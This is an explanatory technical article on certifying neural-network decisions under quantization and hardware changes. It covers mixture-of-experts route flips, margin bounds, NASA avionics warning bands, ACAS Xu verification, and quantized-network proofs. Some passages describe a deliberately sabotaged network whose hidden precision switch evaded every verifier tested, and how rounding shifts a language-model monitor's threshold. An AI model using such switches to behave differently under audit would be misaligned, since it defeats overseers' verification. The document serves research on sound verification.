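# Certifying a model's behaviour after quantization or a hardware change when it makes discrete routing decisions

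## Discrete choices, rounding error and what a certificate claims

A neural network is a large set of numbers, its weights, together with a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps that turns an input into an output. Developers usually test a network in one number format on one kind of chip. The operators who serve it to users often quantize it, which means storing or computing its numbers with fewer bits, for example 4 or 8 instead of 16, to save memory and time. They may also run it on different chips, or with different software on the same chips, without changing its weights. Either way, the arithmetic rounds differently and the outputs shift slightly.

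A slight numerical shift stays slight in a continuous computation, but it may grow when a model makes a discrete choice. Many large language models send each token (a word or a piece of one) through only a few of their many sub-networks, and a tiny change in a score can send the token through a different one. The effect can reach users. Wu and Xu (2026) point out in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* that a quantized model can answer differently on prompts close to a decision such as whether to refuse.

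Anyone who wants to keep relying on the earlier tests needs an argument that connects the reference model to the deployed build. The reference model is the one on which the testers established their claims, at its original precision and on the original software and hardware. The deployed build is the exact combination of weights, number format, software kernels (the low-level programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication) and hardware that serves users. A certificate is a guarantee, stated with its assumptions, that a declared property holds for a declared build on declared inputs.

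### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most of a network's numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. The exponent bits set a number's scale, and the fraction bits set its position within that scale. The format bf16, common in language models, has 8 exponent bits and 7 stored fraction bits. Seven bits give 128 equally spaced values between one power of two and the next, so numbers from 2ᵖ up to 2ᵖ⁺¹ are 2ᵖ⁻⁷ apart. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) uses this formula to explain errors in training. The spacing is about 0.0078 just above 1, 0.0156 just above 2, and 0.125 just above 16.

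Conversion to bf16 normally rounds to the nearest available value, so the error of a single rounding is at most half the spacing between neighbouring values. A number exactly halfway between two values goes to the one whose last bit is zero. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of number formats, reports no notable differences between chip makers on this rounding convention in 21 boundary cases. Another 16-bit format, fp16, has 10 fraction bits, which makes its rounding errors about eight times smaller than bf16's as long as the values stay inside its narrower range. The 32-bit format FP32 has 23 fraction bits.

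A network performs billions of roundings, and their combined effect depends on the order of the operations. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bf16, where the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is past the midpoint between 1 and 1.0078 and so rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that how the numbers are grouped can change the sum.

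Every matrix multiplication contains long sums, and different chips compute them differently, so two machines can disagree in the last bits even when both work correctly. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B* that a graphics processor (GPU) may split a sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combine the parts in a hardware-specific pattern, while an ordinary processor adds from one end to the other. Chips also differ in whether they compute a × b + c as one fused step, which rounds once, or as two steps, which round twice.

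### What quantization changes

Quantization to integers deliberately adds much coarser rounding. A common scheme picks a step size for a block of numbers and stores each number as a whole number of steps. For example, if the weights in a block run from −0.7 to 0.7 and a 4-bit format uses the integers from −7 to 7, the step is 0.1. A weight of 0.234 is stored as the integer 2, and the network computes with 0.2. For numbers inside the range, the error is at most half a step, here 0.05. A single outlier forces a larger step for the whole block, which raises the maximum error for every weight in it.

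How rounding errors behave depends on what the operator quantizes. Weights are the same for every input, so their errors don't change after conversion, and anyone with both the original and quantized weights can list them exactly. Activations, the intermediate values that a network computes as it runs, change with the input, so a bound on their rounding error has to hold for every input that the certificate covers. The KV cache holds the attention keys and values of earlier tokens, so an error stored there re-enters the computation each time a later token uses them.

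An operator cannot protect a discrete choice simply by keeping the component that makes it at full precision, because rounding errors from elsewhere in the model can still reach that component. In *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It*, Gu (2026) kept a language model's selecting component in bf16 and applied simulated 4-bit quantization to the KV cache alone. The altered cache reached that component through attention and changed its selections. According to *Quality-Constrained Routing over a Fixed Pool of Quantized Mixture-of-Experts Instances* (2026), quantized weights also affect selections indirectly, by changing the output of one layer that the next layer uses to make its selection.

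### Routers, thresholds and next tokens

The networks in question are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. Their layers hold many sub-networks, called experts, of which only a few run for each token. A small component, the router or gate, computes a score sᵢ(x) for each expert i from the vector x that represents the token at that layer. Top-k selection keeps the k highest-scoring experts and drops the rest. If S(x) is the selected set, the layer's output is

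y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the experts i in S(x),

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is the weight that the router gives it. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, brought this sparse form of the layer into large language models. They set every rejected score to minus infinity before applying the softmax, the function that turns scores into positive weights with a sum of 1. The rejected experts then have weight zero, and the chip need not run them. Later models vary the recipe for the weights, but the selection step is the same.

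Shazeer and colleagues noted that the selection creates "theoretically scary discontinuities", but said they had not seen these cause a problem in practice. They were concerned with whether such a network would train. Someone certifying one cannot rely on that observation, because a route flip can make a layer's output jump. A route flip is a change, relative to the reference model, in the set of experts selected for a token in a layer. OLMoE-1B-7B, the small open model that Gu studied, selects 8 of 64 experts in each of its 16 layers, so every token has 16 opportunities for a route flip.

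Other discrete choices have the same form as top-k routing. In greedy decoding, a language model emits the token with the highest score, which is top-k selection with k = 1 over a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. A token flip occurs when the highest-scoring token differs from the reference model's, given the same preceding text. A threshold test ("raise the alarm if the score reaches 0.5") is a choice between two options, one of which has a constant score. In *When Can Depth Replace Precision?*, Soltanalian (2026) treats identical classifications, identical tokens and identical top-k routes as instances of one requirement, that two builds make the same decision on every input in a declared domain. This requirement is weaker than equality of outputs, because two builds can produce slightly different numbers on every input and still make the same decisions.

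### The margin rule

A small error can change a choice only if the choice was close. The margin m is the gap between the lowest selected score and the highest rejected one or, for a threshold test, the distance from the score to the threshold. If no score in the deployed build differs from its reference value by more than e, and m is greater than 2e, the selected set cannot change.

The proof takes a few lines. Let i be any selected option and j any rejected one, with reference scores sᵢ and sⱼ and deployed scores s′ᵢ and s′ⱼ. The selected score can fall by at most e, so s′ᵢ ≥ sᵢ − e. The rejected score can rise by at most e, so s′ⱼ ≤ sⱼ + e. Subtracting gives

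s′ᵢ − s′ⱼ ≥ (sᵢ − sⱼ) − 2e ≥ m − 2e > 0.

Every option in the original set therefore still outranks every option outside it. The set has exactly k members, so it is still the top k. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) states the same result for router scores as a requirement that the largest error be below half the margin.

Suppose three experts A, B and C have scores 2.10, 1.95 and 1.90, and k = 2. The router selects A and B, and the margin is 1.95 − 1.90 = 0.05. The gap between A and B doesn't affect which two experts run. If each score can change by at most e = 0.02, then 2e = 0.04, which is less than the margin. In the worst case B falls to 1.93 and C rises to 1.92, so the router still selects B. If e = 0.03, then 2e = 0.06, which exceeds the margin, and the selection is no longer guaranteed because B could fall to 1.92 while C rises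 to 1.93.

When the condition fails, the choice may flip or stay the same. With e = 0.03, for example, both scores might rise together, to 1.98 and 1.93, or hardly move at all, and the choice would not change. The rule can never prove a flip, because an upper limit on the error always allows for an error of zero. Other methods also treat an unknown outcome as a separate result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes software that verifies properties of networks as returning true, false or unknown, and Soltanalian's procedure has "unresolved" as an intended answer. Anyone who reads the share of unresolved cases as a flip rate will overstate how often choices flip, perhaps by a lot.

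The margin rule is stricter than necessary in some cases. A threshold is normally a constant that every build stores exactly, so only the quantity compared with it can change, and m > e is enough. When scores are ranked, an equal shift in all of them doesn't change the order, so only the differences between their errors matter. Wu and Xu therefore measure the range of the errors (the largest minus the smallest), which is never more than 2e and can be much less. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for the token to change in greedy decoding. A competitor's score must gain more on the leader's than the original gap between them. Applying this condition requires knowing the actual errors on the given input, whereas the margin rule requires only an upper bound on them.

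Whether rounding can change a choice depends on the size of the scores as well as the gap between them. Near 2, bf16 rounds by at most 0.0078, so the final rounding of the three scores above could not by itself erase a margin of 0.05. Adding 14.10 to all three leaves the exact softmax weights unchanged but raises B and C to 16.05 and 16.00. Because bf16 has no value between 16 and 16.125, both round to 16. The choice between them then depends on the tie-breaking rule, which a certificate has to declare. Du and colleagues found such ties in 30 of 59 prompts on which a small language model gave different greedy outputs in bf16 and fp16. In those 30, the two leading tokens had exactly equal bf16 scores at the step they measured.

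Obtaining e is the hard part of using the rule, because e has to cover all the error accumulated by the time the score is computed, including error from earlier layers. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) proves that no selection in a sequence changes if the accumulated error stays inside the margin at every step. The theorem also assumes a limit on how strongly each step can amplify an error when its route is held fixed. If the margin at one selection is too thin for the accumulated error, the theorem gives no guarantee for later steps.

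### Three kinds of claim

Claims about a deployed build differ in strength, and people easily confuse them. The strongest claim is that the build gives identical bits. If it does, every earlier test result on the inputs the claim covers carries over without further argument. The certified property is equality, and the certificate has to specify both sides of the comparison down to kernels, order of addition and tie-breaking. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish this from determinism, which means only that one machine in one environment repeats its own results. For example, Du and colleagues used settings that made repeated runs identical within each format, but the same model on the same hardware still produced different text in bf16 and fp16.

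Different chips can produce identical bits, but the computation runs more slowly. Donaghy and colleagues achieved this when training a model of 1.6 billion parameters on Nvidia GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary processors, by imposing one order of addition and one convention for each ambiguous operation. Their result shows that the arithmetic can be made identical across chips, but not that any commercial service does this. Quantization changes the weights themselves, so a quantized model generally no longer matches the reference model bit for bit, though two machines running the same quantized build can still match each other.

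A weaker claim is a proved bound. It may limit output drift, the size of the difference between the outputs of the deployed build and the reference model on the same input, or it may establish that a decision stays the same, as the margin rule does. The certificate must specify a set of inputs, and the proof must hold for every input in it. The certificate must also specify the build, and Szász and colleagues found that existing practice falls short here. The verifiers they examined prove properties of the network as a function on real numbers, but users receive the result of a floating-point computation whose order of operations may vary from run to run. A correct proof about the real-number function does not cover that computation. Szász and colleagues define the deployed network's output as the set of all results that its environment can produce, and require the property to hold for each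 one. Low precision does not always prevent such a proof. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which quantization can have a bounded rounding error, as a route to proofs that cover the deployed network.

The third claim is a statistical bound on the failure rate. Testers draw inputs at random from a declared distribution, run the build and count failures against a declared criterion. Suppose 300 independent prompts all pass. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, this would happen with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, so the testers can state with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. This bound does not apply to a particular prompt, or to prompts from someone who searches for failures. Wu and Xu's "kernel contracts" specify most of what such a claim needs: the pair of builds, the slices of traffic, a measure with its threshold, and the fraction of inputs allowed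 to exceed it. The contracts also have "hard" clauses, which permit no violations. Finding no violations in a sample of traffic does not prove that such a clause holds for all inputs.

A certificate should declare its inputs as carefully as its other terms. *CertMoE* (2026) guarantees, "with probability at least 1 − α", that the experts selected for an altered text lie within a pool computed from the original text. This guarantee covers changes in wording but not quantizing the model to 4 bits.

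An engineer can also combine proofs with statistics. Once they have proved a value of e for a build, they can check the margin on each input and obtain a guarantee wherever it exceeds 2e. They can then estimate from a random sample how much of the traffic has no guarantee, and either use the reference model for that traffic or test further.

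## Threshold tests in flight software

Aviation researchers have developed a check of this kind for conventional programs. Software that keeps aircraft apart contains many threshold tests, such as whether a drone is inside a permitted area. Engineers can prove such a program correct for real numbers, but the aircraft runs it in floating point. *Eliminating Unstable Tests in Floating-Point Programs* (Titolo, Muñoz and colleagues, 2018) defines a conditional statement as an unstable test if at least one input makes it take a different branch in floating-point arithmetic than in exact arithmetic. This definition compares the program with its exact computation rather than with another build.

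One example in *Automatic Generation of Guard-Stable Floating-Point Code* (Titolo, Moscato and colleagues, 2020) is eps_line, a short function from a program that resolves conflicts between aircraft. From a horizontal position (p₁, p₂) and velocity (v₁, v₂), it computes q = p₁v₂ − p₂v₁ and returns 1 if q is positive, −1 if q is negative and 0 if q is zero. The result determines which way an aircraft turns. The two aircraft coordinate implicitly, with each computing its own turn, so the two turns must be compatible. The paper lists uncoordinated manoeuvres among the possible consequences of rounding.

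For example, let p₁ = 1 + 2⁻³⁰, v₂ = 1 − 2⁻³⁰ and p₂ = v₁ = 1. Double precision, the 64-bit format with 52 stored fraction bits, represents all four numbers exactly. The exact value of p₁v₂ is 1 − 2⁻⁶⁰, so q is −2⁻⁶⁰ and the correct answer is −1. In double precision the product rounds to 1, q becomes 0, and the function returns 0. A chip that fuses this multiplication with the subtraction gets −2⁻⁶⁰ and returns −1, so the same source code can give different answers on two chips.

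### The warning band

The remedy starts with a proved bound e on the rounding error of the tested expression, so that the computed value x̃ and the exact value x satisfy |x̃ − x| ≤ e for every input in a declared range. The original program takes branch A when x̃ > t and branch B otherwise. The new program takes A when x̃ > t + e, takes B when x̃ ≤ t − e, and otherwise returns a warning.

The exact value is always within e of x̃, so whenever the new program takes a branch, exact arithmetic would take the same one. This is the margin rule applied to a single score, except that the program measures the margin from its computed value instead of the exact one.

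Titolo and colleagues proved a general version of this result in PVS, a proof assistant that checks each step of a proof. Whenever the new program returns an answer, the original program takes the same branch in both kinds of arithmetic and returns the same answer. If the original would take different branches in the two, the new program returns a warning. So two builds, each with its own proved e, take the same branch on any input for which neither returns a warning. The theorem does not limit how often warnings occur, and the surrounding system has to handle them.

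Computing the threshold t + e can itself introduce a rounding error. The 2018 method avoided this by handling only comparisons with zero. A naive correction to a general comparison adds an operation, whose error needs another correction, and so on without end. Titolo, Moscato and Muñoz (2020), in *Automatic generation and verification of test-stable floating-point code*, solved this by rewriting a < b as a − b < 0 and bounding the error of the whole difference, including the subtraction.

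### Computing the band for eps_line

For inputs between −100 and 100 in double precision, Titolo and colleagues obtained e ≈ 6.48 × 10⁻¹² from PRECiSA, a program that bounds rounding errors and produces a proof of each bound for PVS to check. A count by hand gives the same figure:

- Rounding an input near 100 changes it by at most 2⁻⁴⁷, or 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁵. The formula multiplies each of the four input errors by up to 100, which contributes 2.84 × 10⁻¹² in total.
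- Each product can reach 10,000, where one rounding costs at most 2⁻⁴⁰. The two products contribute 1.82 × 10⁻¹².
- The difference can reach 20,000, where one rounding costs at most 2⁻³⁹, or another 1.82 × 10⁻¹².

The new function returns 1 if the computed q exceeds 6.48 × 10⁻¹², −1 if it is below −6.48 × 10⁻¹², and otherwise a warning. In the example above, the chip without the fused step computes 0 and the chip with it computes −2⁻⁶⁰, about −8.7 × 10⁻¹⁹. Both values lie between the two thresholds, so both chips return a warning instead of conflicting answers.

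This protection reduces availability, meaning how often the program gives a usable answer. The new function can never return 0, because a computed q of zero always lies in the band. If q is exactly zero and the original function correctly returned 0, the new function returns a warning instead.

Changing the number format changes e but not the theorem. Single precision (FP32) has 29 fewer fraction bits than double precision, so each rounding error can be 2²⁹ times larger, and the same count gives e ≈ 0.0035. In bf16, e would be 228. If an engineer moved the program to single precision and kept the old e, the program would still return warnings, but its proof would no longer apply. NASA's *PRECiSA* page describes a companion tool, ReFlow, that takes the target precision as input and generates the matching C code.

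### Geofences and aircraft separation

The 2018 paper also tested the method on PolyCARP, a NASA library that can determine whether a drone is inside a geofence, a region with a polygonal boundary. The algorithm records which quadrant around the drone each corner of the polygon lies in, then adds up how far each edge turns around the drone. A wrong branch on one edge can reverse the final answer, even when the drone is far from the boundary. For example, when the drone is level with a distant corner, that corner lies on or near the line between two quadrants, where the quadrant test can take the wrong branch.

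Titolo and colleagues ran the original and transformed functions on random points in the square around a polygon, and the two gave the same results. For points very close to the edges, the transformed function always returned a warning. Some of these warnings were false, because the original function had taken the correct branch. The share of false warnings tended to 50 per cent as the points approached the edge. *Provably Correct Floating-Point Implementation of a Point-in-Polygon Algorithm*, by Moscato, Titolo and colleagues, addresses the same geofencing problem.

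False warnings can also occur because e is a worst case over the whole input range, while the error on a particular input may be much smaller. DAIDALUS, NASA's library for keeping unmanned aircraft away from other traffic, has a function that computes when two aircraft will reach the same altitude. If s is their difference in altitude and v their relative vertical speed, the function returns −s/v when sv < 0 and 0 otherwise. For s and v between 1 and 1,000, Titolo and colleagues used e = 1.72 × 10⁻¹⁰ and bounded the output error by 2.78 × 10⁻¹² whenever the function returns no warning. This range doesn't test the band, because sv is always at least 1.

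Extending the range to include values down to −1,000 leaves e unchanged, since e depends on the largest magnitudes. If s is 0.00001 metres and v is −0.000001 metres per second, their product is −10⁻¹¹, which is inside the band, so the function returns a warning. The warning is false, because the correct answer is 10 seconds and rounding cannot change the sign of a product of this size. It is harmless in practice because the altitude difference is only a hundredth of a millimetre.

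Applying the method to a larger program took much more work. In *A provably correct floating-point implementation of Well Clear Avionics Concepts*, Ferreira, Moscato and colleagues applied it to the DAIDALUS module that decides whether two aircraft are "well clear", meaning that specified distances and times between them stay outside set thresholds. An industry standard for detect-and-avoid systems includes DAIDALUS as a reference implementation. Earlier work had proved properties of its algorithms for real numbers, but had only tested the running code against those algorithms.

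PRECiSA could not process this module directly because it did not support some features of the specification language and the many branches slowed its analysis. Ferreira and colleagues rewrote the specification by hand in a simpler form and divided it into six cases, according to whether the aircraft's horizontal separation was changing and whether their vertical separation was shrinking, constant or growing. They proved in PVS that the six cases together match the original. PRECiSA then generated C code for each case, with warnings and error bounds, and the team wrote by hand the function that selects the case. They also verified that the generated code cannot overflow. The method can therefore handle a real avionics module, but a few pages of formulas needed considerable expert effort.

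### A shifted threshold in a language-model monitor

*LatentAudit* (Yu, Xing and Han, 2026), a recent monitor for language models, uses a one-sided version of the same idea to check whether a model's answer follows from documents that a search system retrieved for it. It averages some of the model's activations into one vector, measures that vector's distance D from a vector representing the documents, and flags the answer if D exceeds a threshold τ. In one set of examples, τ is about 5.4, and D is 3.2 for an answer that the documents support and 7.8 for one that they contradict.

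An operator may want to prove to outsiders that the monitor ran correctly without revealing the activations. The cryptographic proof works on integers, so the system multiplies each number by 2ᵏ and rounds it. This fixed-point conversion can move a score across the threshold τ, so in an appendix Yu and colleagues lower the threshold to τ − ε(k), where ε(k) is an allowance for the drift. If ε(k) really is an upper limit on the drift, the converted monitor will flag every answer that the original flags. It gives no separate warning, and it may also flag acceptable answers just below τ.

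The appendix gives ε(k) a worst-case bound of O(d·2⁻ᵏ·λ), where d is the number of entries in each vector and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that weights the distance. For Llama-3-8B, one of the models tested, d is 4,096, so d·2⁻ᵏ is 0.0625 at k = 16. Calculating a usable margin also requires λ and the constant factor that the O notation omits, which depends on how large the vectors can be. The bound applies to the squared distance, D², but the appendix subtracts ε(k) from the threshold on D itself. A certificate would have to specify which quantity its margin covers, because near D = 5.4 a change of 0.04 in D changes D² by about 0.43.

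Yu and colleagues observed a maximum drift of about 0.04 at k = 16. From this they conclude that no answer the original monitor classifies as hazardous will pass the converted one. The measurement does not establish this, because an input outside the sample may drift further. The largest observed drift is therefore only a lower limit on the true maximum.

If the sampling method were declared, the same measurement could show, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most about 3/n of the traffic drifts further than the maximum observed in n independent answers. For n = 1,800, the size of the paper's main evaluation sets, this is 0.17 per cent, but Yu and colleagues give no sample size for the drift measurement. They also report that the 16-bit conversion preserves 99.8 per cent of the monitor's AUROC, which measures how well its scores separate supported answers from unsupported ones. AUROC summarises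 how the scores rank the whole test set and does not count the answers that crossed the threshold.

A proof would need declared limits on the vectors and the matrix, and an explicit error count like the one for eps_line. The count would have to include the matrix entries, which the conversion also rounds.

### How many decisions fall in the band

How often warnings occur depends on how many scores lie near the threshold. If f(t) is the density of scores at t, or the share of inputs per unit of score, a band of width 2e contains roughly 2e × f(t) of the inputs. For a one-sided shift, the width is ε. For example, if 2 per cent of a monitor's answers scored between 5.3 and 5.4, the density would be 0.2 per unit, and lowering the threshold by 0.04 would flag about another 0.8 per cent of answers.

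This share is an estimate of how many decisions lack a guarantee, and fewer than that flip. An error of size r changes the decision only if the score is within r of the threshold and the error moves it across. The flip rate is therefore roughly f(t) times the average size of the error. If errors are spread evenly between −e and e and do not depend on the score, their average size is e/2, and only a quarter of the inputs in the band flip. Exactly at the threshold, an error is equally likely to move the score either way, which may explain why half of the geofence warnings closest to the edge were false.

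For eps_line, the density can be calculated exactly if the four inputs are independent and uniform between −100 and 100. Each product, divided by 10,000, then has density −½ ln|u| between −1 and 1. The density at zero of the difference between the two products is the integral of the square of this function, which equals 1, so f(0) is 1/10,000 in the original units. The estimated share of warnings is about 1.3 in 10¹⁵ in double precision, 7 in 10 million in single precision and 4.6 per cent in bf16.

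The estimate assumes a nearly constant density across the band, which becomes less accurate as the band widens. It also depends on which inputs the operator counts. If position and velocity are relative to the other aircraft, as in DAIDALUS, q is zero when one aircraft is heading straight towards or away from the other. Encounters on a collision course therefore cluster near the threshold, so a function that runs only during conflicts would return warnings more often than the uniform calculation suggests.

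## Collision-avoidance networks, from verified model to deployed arithmetic

An engineer can count the rounding errors in eps_line by hand because the function has only a few operations. The same problem arises in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, but its neural networks have thousands of operations. Its developers first computed a lookup table of the best advisory for each situation. The table took more than 2 GB of memory, a concern for certified avionics hardware, so they trained 45 small networks to approximate it in less than 3 MB. An early prototype of these networks became a standard test case for verification tools.

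Once a second, the system uses seven inputs to choose one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values) determine which of the 45 networks it uses. That network takes the other five inputs, which are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and computes a score for each advisory. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

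The system therefore makes two discrete choices at each step, a network and an advisory. If rounding changes the advisory, the aircraft turns differently and the system uses a different network one second later.

### Proofs about single networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that can prove that a property of one of these networks holds for every input in a region. Each network has 300 hidden neurons in six layers of 50. A neuron computes a weighted sum x of its inputs and outputs max(0, x), a function called ReLU. For a fixed pattern of positive and negative sums, the network is a linear function that linear programming can check, but 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns.

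Reluplex avoids checking most combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, lets them temporarily violate the ReLU function, and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits the problem into a positive and a negative case for a neuron only after repairing that neuron five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of each variable, which can show that a neuron's sum has the same sign throughout the region. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10 per cent of the neurons resolved the rest.

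Reluplex searches for an input that violates a property, and if none exists, the property holds. It proved that 42 networks never favour "clear of conflict" in specified encounters with an intruder directly ahead. For 41 networks, it proved in about 110 hours of computation that the clear-of-conflict score stays below a fixed threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower. It ran out of time on the other four. It also proved local robustness around some inputs, meaning that no input within a small distance changes the advisory. In one network, it found an input for which the output was inconsistent with the original lookup table, which Katz and colleagues planned to correct by retraining.

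### From single outputs to whole flights

A proof of this kind covers one evaluation of one network, but a collision depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whole flights under the favourable assumptions that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory at once, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed.

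The word "quantized" in their subtitle refers to the aircraft's state, not the network's weights. Before running a network, their modified system rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid, with steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees in the first attempt. The network still computes in floating point. Every state in a grid cell gives the network the same inputs, so one run gives the advisory for the whole cell.

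The search starts from every possible near-collision, defined as a horizontal separation below 500 feet with no vertical separation, and works backwards one second at a time. It keeps only the earlier states in which the networks would have issued the advisory that leads to the near-collision. If it reaches a state outside the system's operating range of 60,760 feet, it has found a flight that begins safely and ends in a near-collision. If every branch ends before reaching such a state, the modified system is safe.

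The search found unsafe flights within about a minute, and Bak and Tran reproduced them in the original system without the grid. In one, the aircraft carrying the system was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision, as the angle to the intruder wrapped from −180 to 180 degrees. A tiny rounding error near that point could cause the same jump, moving the network's input from one end of its range to the other.

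Random testing finds such flights far less reliably. Among encounters in which the vertical separation was shrinking, a batch of 1.5 million random simulations contained 0.07 unsafe flights on average. A statistical bound from one batch would have been correct for randomly drawn encounters, but most batches would have contained no sign of the fault.

Bak and Tran proved the modified system safe when the aircraft carrying it flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes on a large server. It does not extend to the original system, which uses unrounded states.

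After a change of hardware, an engineer could keep the networks' part of such a proof if the networks gave the same advisories on the new chip at every grid point the proof used. The engineer would still have to allow for states so close to a cell boundary that the new chip rounds them into the neighbouring cell. The search also solves geometric problems by linear programming, so a full certificate would have to bound the rounding in those calculations.

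### From real numbers to floating point

Reluplex treats a network as a function on real numbers, but its own calculations also involve rounding. It uses double precision because exact fractions would usually be at least ten times slower. After every 5,000 main steps, it measures the accumulated error and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds 10⁻⁶. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this "does not guarantee soundness", so Reluplex could report a false property as proved.

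Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors can be exploited to break such results. They tested MIPVerify, a tool designed to prove robustness or find a counterexample, on small image classifiers. They dimmed each image until MIPVerify only just reported it as robust, which meant the smallest margin in the surrounding region was barely above zero. They then took the image in that region with the smallest margin and made random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to its pixels, looking for a rounding error that would change the classification.

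Jia and Rinard tried this on 64 images with five programs for computing a convolution, the main operation in these classifiers, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Each classifier's weights stayed the same, but the number of successes depended heavily on the program. On the same GPU, it was 8 out of 64 for matrix multiplication and 32 out of 64 for the Winograd method, which is faster but has larger rounding errors. Jia and Rinard looked for images at the edge of robustness, so these are not failure rates for ordinary images. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports violations around unaltered test images too.

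A robustness proof normally establishes that the margin is above zero throughout a region, but under the margin rule the deployed build needs a margin above 2e. The engineer can use the verifier to prove this stronger property instead. Jia and Rinard warn against guessing the extra margin, because e depends on the implementation and the verifier's own errors need a bound too. They recommend that developers of sound verifiers state which implementations their results cover.

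Szász and colleagues showed how large the gap can be in a network designed to exploit it. They added a neuron to a digit classifier that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right. In single precision 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so the result is 0, while in double precision it is 1. The rest of the network uses this value as a switch. One version classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11 per cent in single precision. Another network used a switch that depends on the order of addition. On a GPU, its accuracy changed between the same two values when the batch size (the number of images processed together) went from 1 to 10. None of the ten verifier configurations they tested detected the precision switch.

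Ordinary networks need not behave like these sabotaged ones, but the experiment rules out a single small value of e that holds for every network, so the engineer has to calculate e from the weights. A standard result in numerical analysis limits the rounding error in a sum of n numbers, added in any order, to (n − 1)u times the sum of their absolute values. Here u is half the gap between 1 and the next larger representable number, or 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. For the three numbers in the switch, this gives a bound of about 4. The actual error is 1, so a verifier that included the bound would not overlook the switch.

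A rounding-error bound that covers every order of addition is loose. A neuron in an ACAS Xu hidden layer typically adds 50 products and a constant. In single precision the bound is about 3 × 10⁻⁶ of the sum of the terms' absolute values, but it would be about 20 per cent if a chip kept the running sum in bf16. Szász and colleagues point out that a fixed, known order allows tighter proofs. A verifier that follows the same order, precision and rounding rules as the deployed network can use ordinary interval bounds and still cover the network's actual output. Later work on certificates for floating-point execution includes *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

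### Networks that compute with integers

Integer addition gives the same answer in any order, as long as the total does not overflow. Jia and Rinard therefore suggest quantization as a way to make proofs reliable. If every activation is a multiple of s₀ and every weight a multiple of s₁, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of s₀s₁. If a chip computes the sum in floating point with an error below half of s₀s₁, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value, so two chips that meet this condition agree exactly.

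The proof has to be about the quantized network itself. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) showed that quantizing a network can make it lose robustness, and that adding bits does not necessarily restore it. For example, suppose a score of 0.32 has to exceed a threshold of 0.3. With one bit after the binary point, the score rounds to 0.5 and passes. With two bits it rounds to 0.25 and fails, and with three bits it rounds to 0.375 and passes again. Giacobbe and colleagues constructed a network with four hidden neurons that follows this pattern, so that around a chosen input its one-bit and three-bit versions are robust but its two-bit version is not.

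The largest possible rounding error does halve with each extra bit. In the example it is 0.25 with one bit, 0.125 with two and 0.0625 with three. All of these exceed the 0.02 between the score and the threshold, so a margin test gives no guarantee. With five or more bits the error is at most about 0.016, and the decision is guaranteed. So although an extra bit can reverse a particular decision, it cannot invalidate a guarantee based on the largest possible error.

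To check quantized networks exactly, Giacobbe and colleagues translated every integer operation, including each truncation, into a logical formula about individual bits and gave it to a general-purpose solver. For a digit classifier with 890 neurons and 6 to 10 bits, the solver found every attack within 16 hours, with a median time of 3 hours 41 minutes. This required regrouping each long sum as a balanced tree. With the usual left-to-right sum, the solver ran out of time on every case above 6 bits.

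Reluplex analyses the real-number version of a network, and its conclusions were sometimes false for the quantized versions, more often at lower precision. The problem also affects properties other than robustness. For a network that predicts students' mathematics grades, Giacobbe and colleagues calculated the largest possible difference between its predictions for two students who differ only in gender. This difference grew as the number of bits fell.

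### Bounding the difference between two networks

An engineer may prefer to keep the claims already established for the reference model and bound how far the quantized model's outputs drift from the reference outputs. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) presents a method for finding a bound that holds for every input in a region when both weights and activations are quantized. The method tracks the difference between the two networks from layer to layer, because calculating each network's output range separately and subtracting gives very loose bounds.

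A network with one hidden neuron shows why it helps to track the difference between the original and quantized networks directly. Suppose the input x is between 1 and 2 and the neuron computes h = max(0, 0.7x). Rounding the weight to the nearest multiple of 0.25 changes it to 0.75, so the quantized neuron computes h′ = 0.75x. Bounding the two outputs separately puts h between 0.7 and 1.4 and h′ between 0.75 and 1.5, which implies only that h′ − h is between −0.65 and 0.8. Tracking the difference directly gives h′ − h = 0.05x, which is between 0.05 and 0.1.

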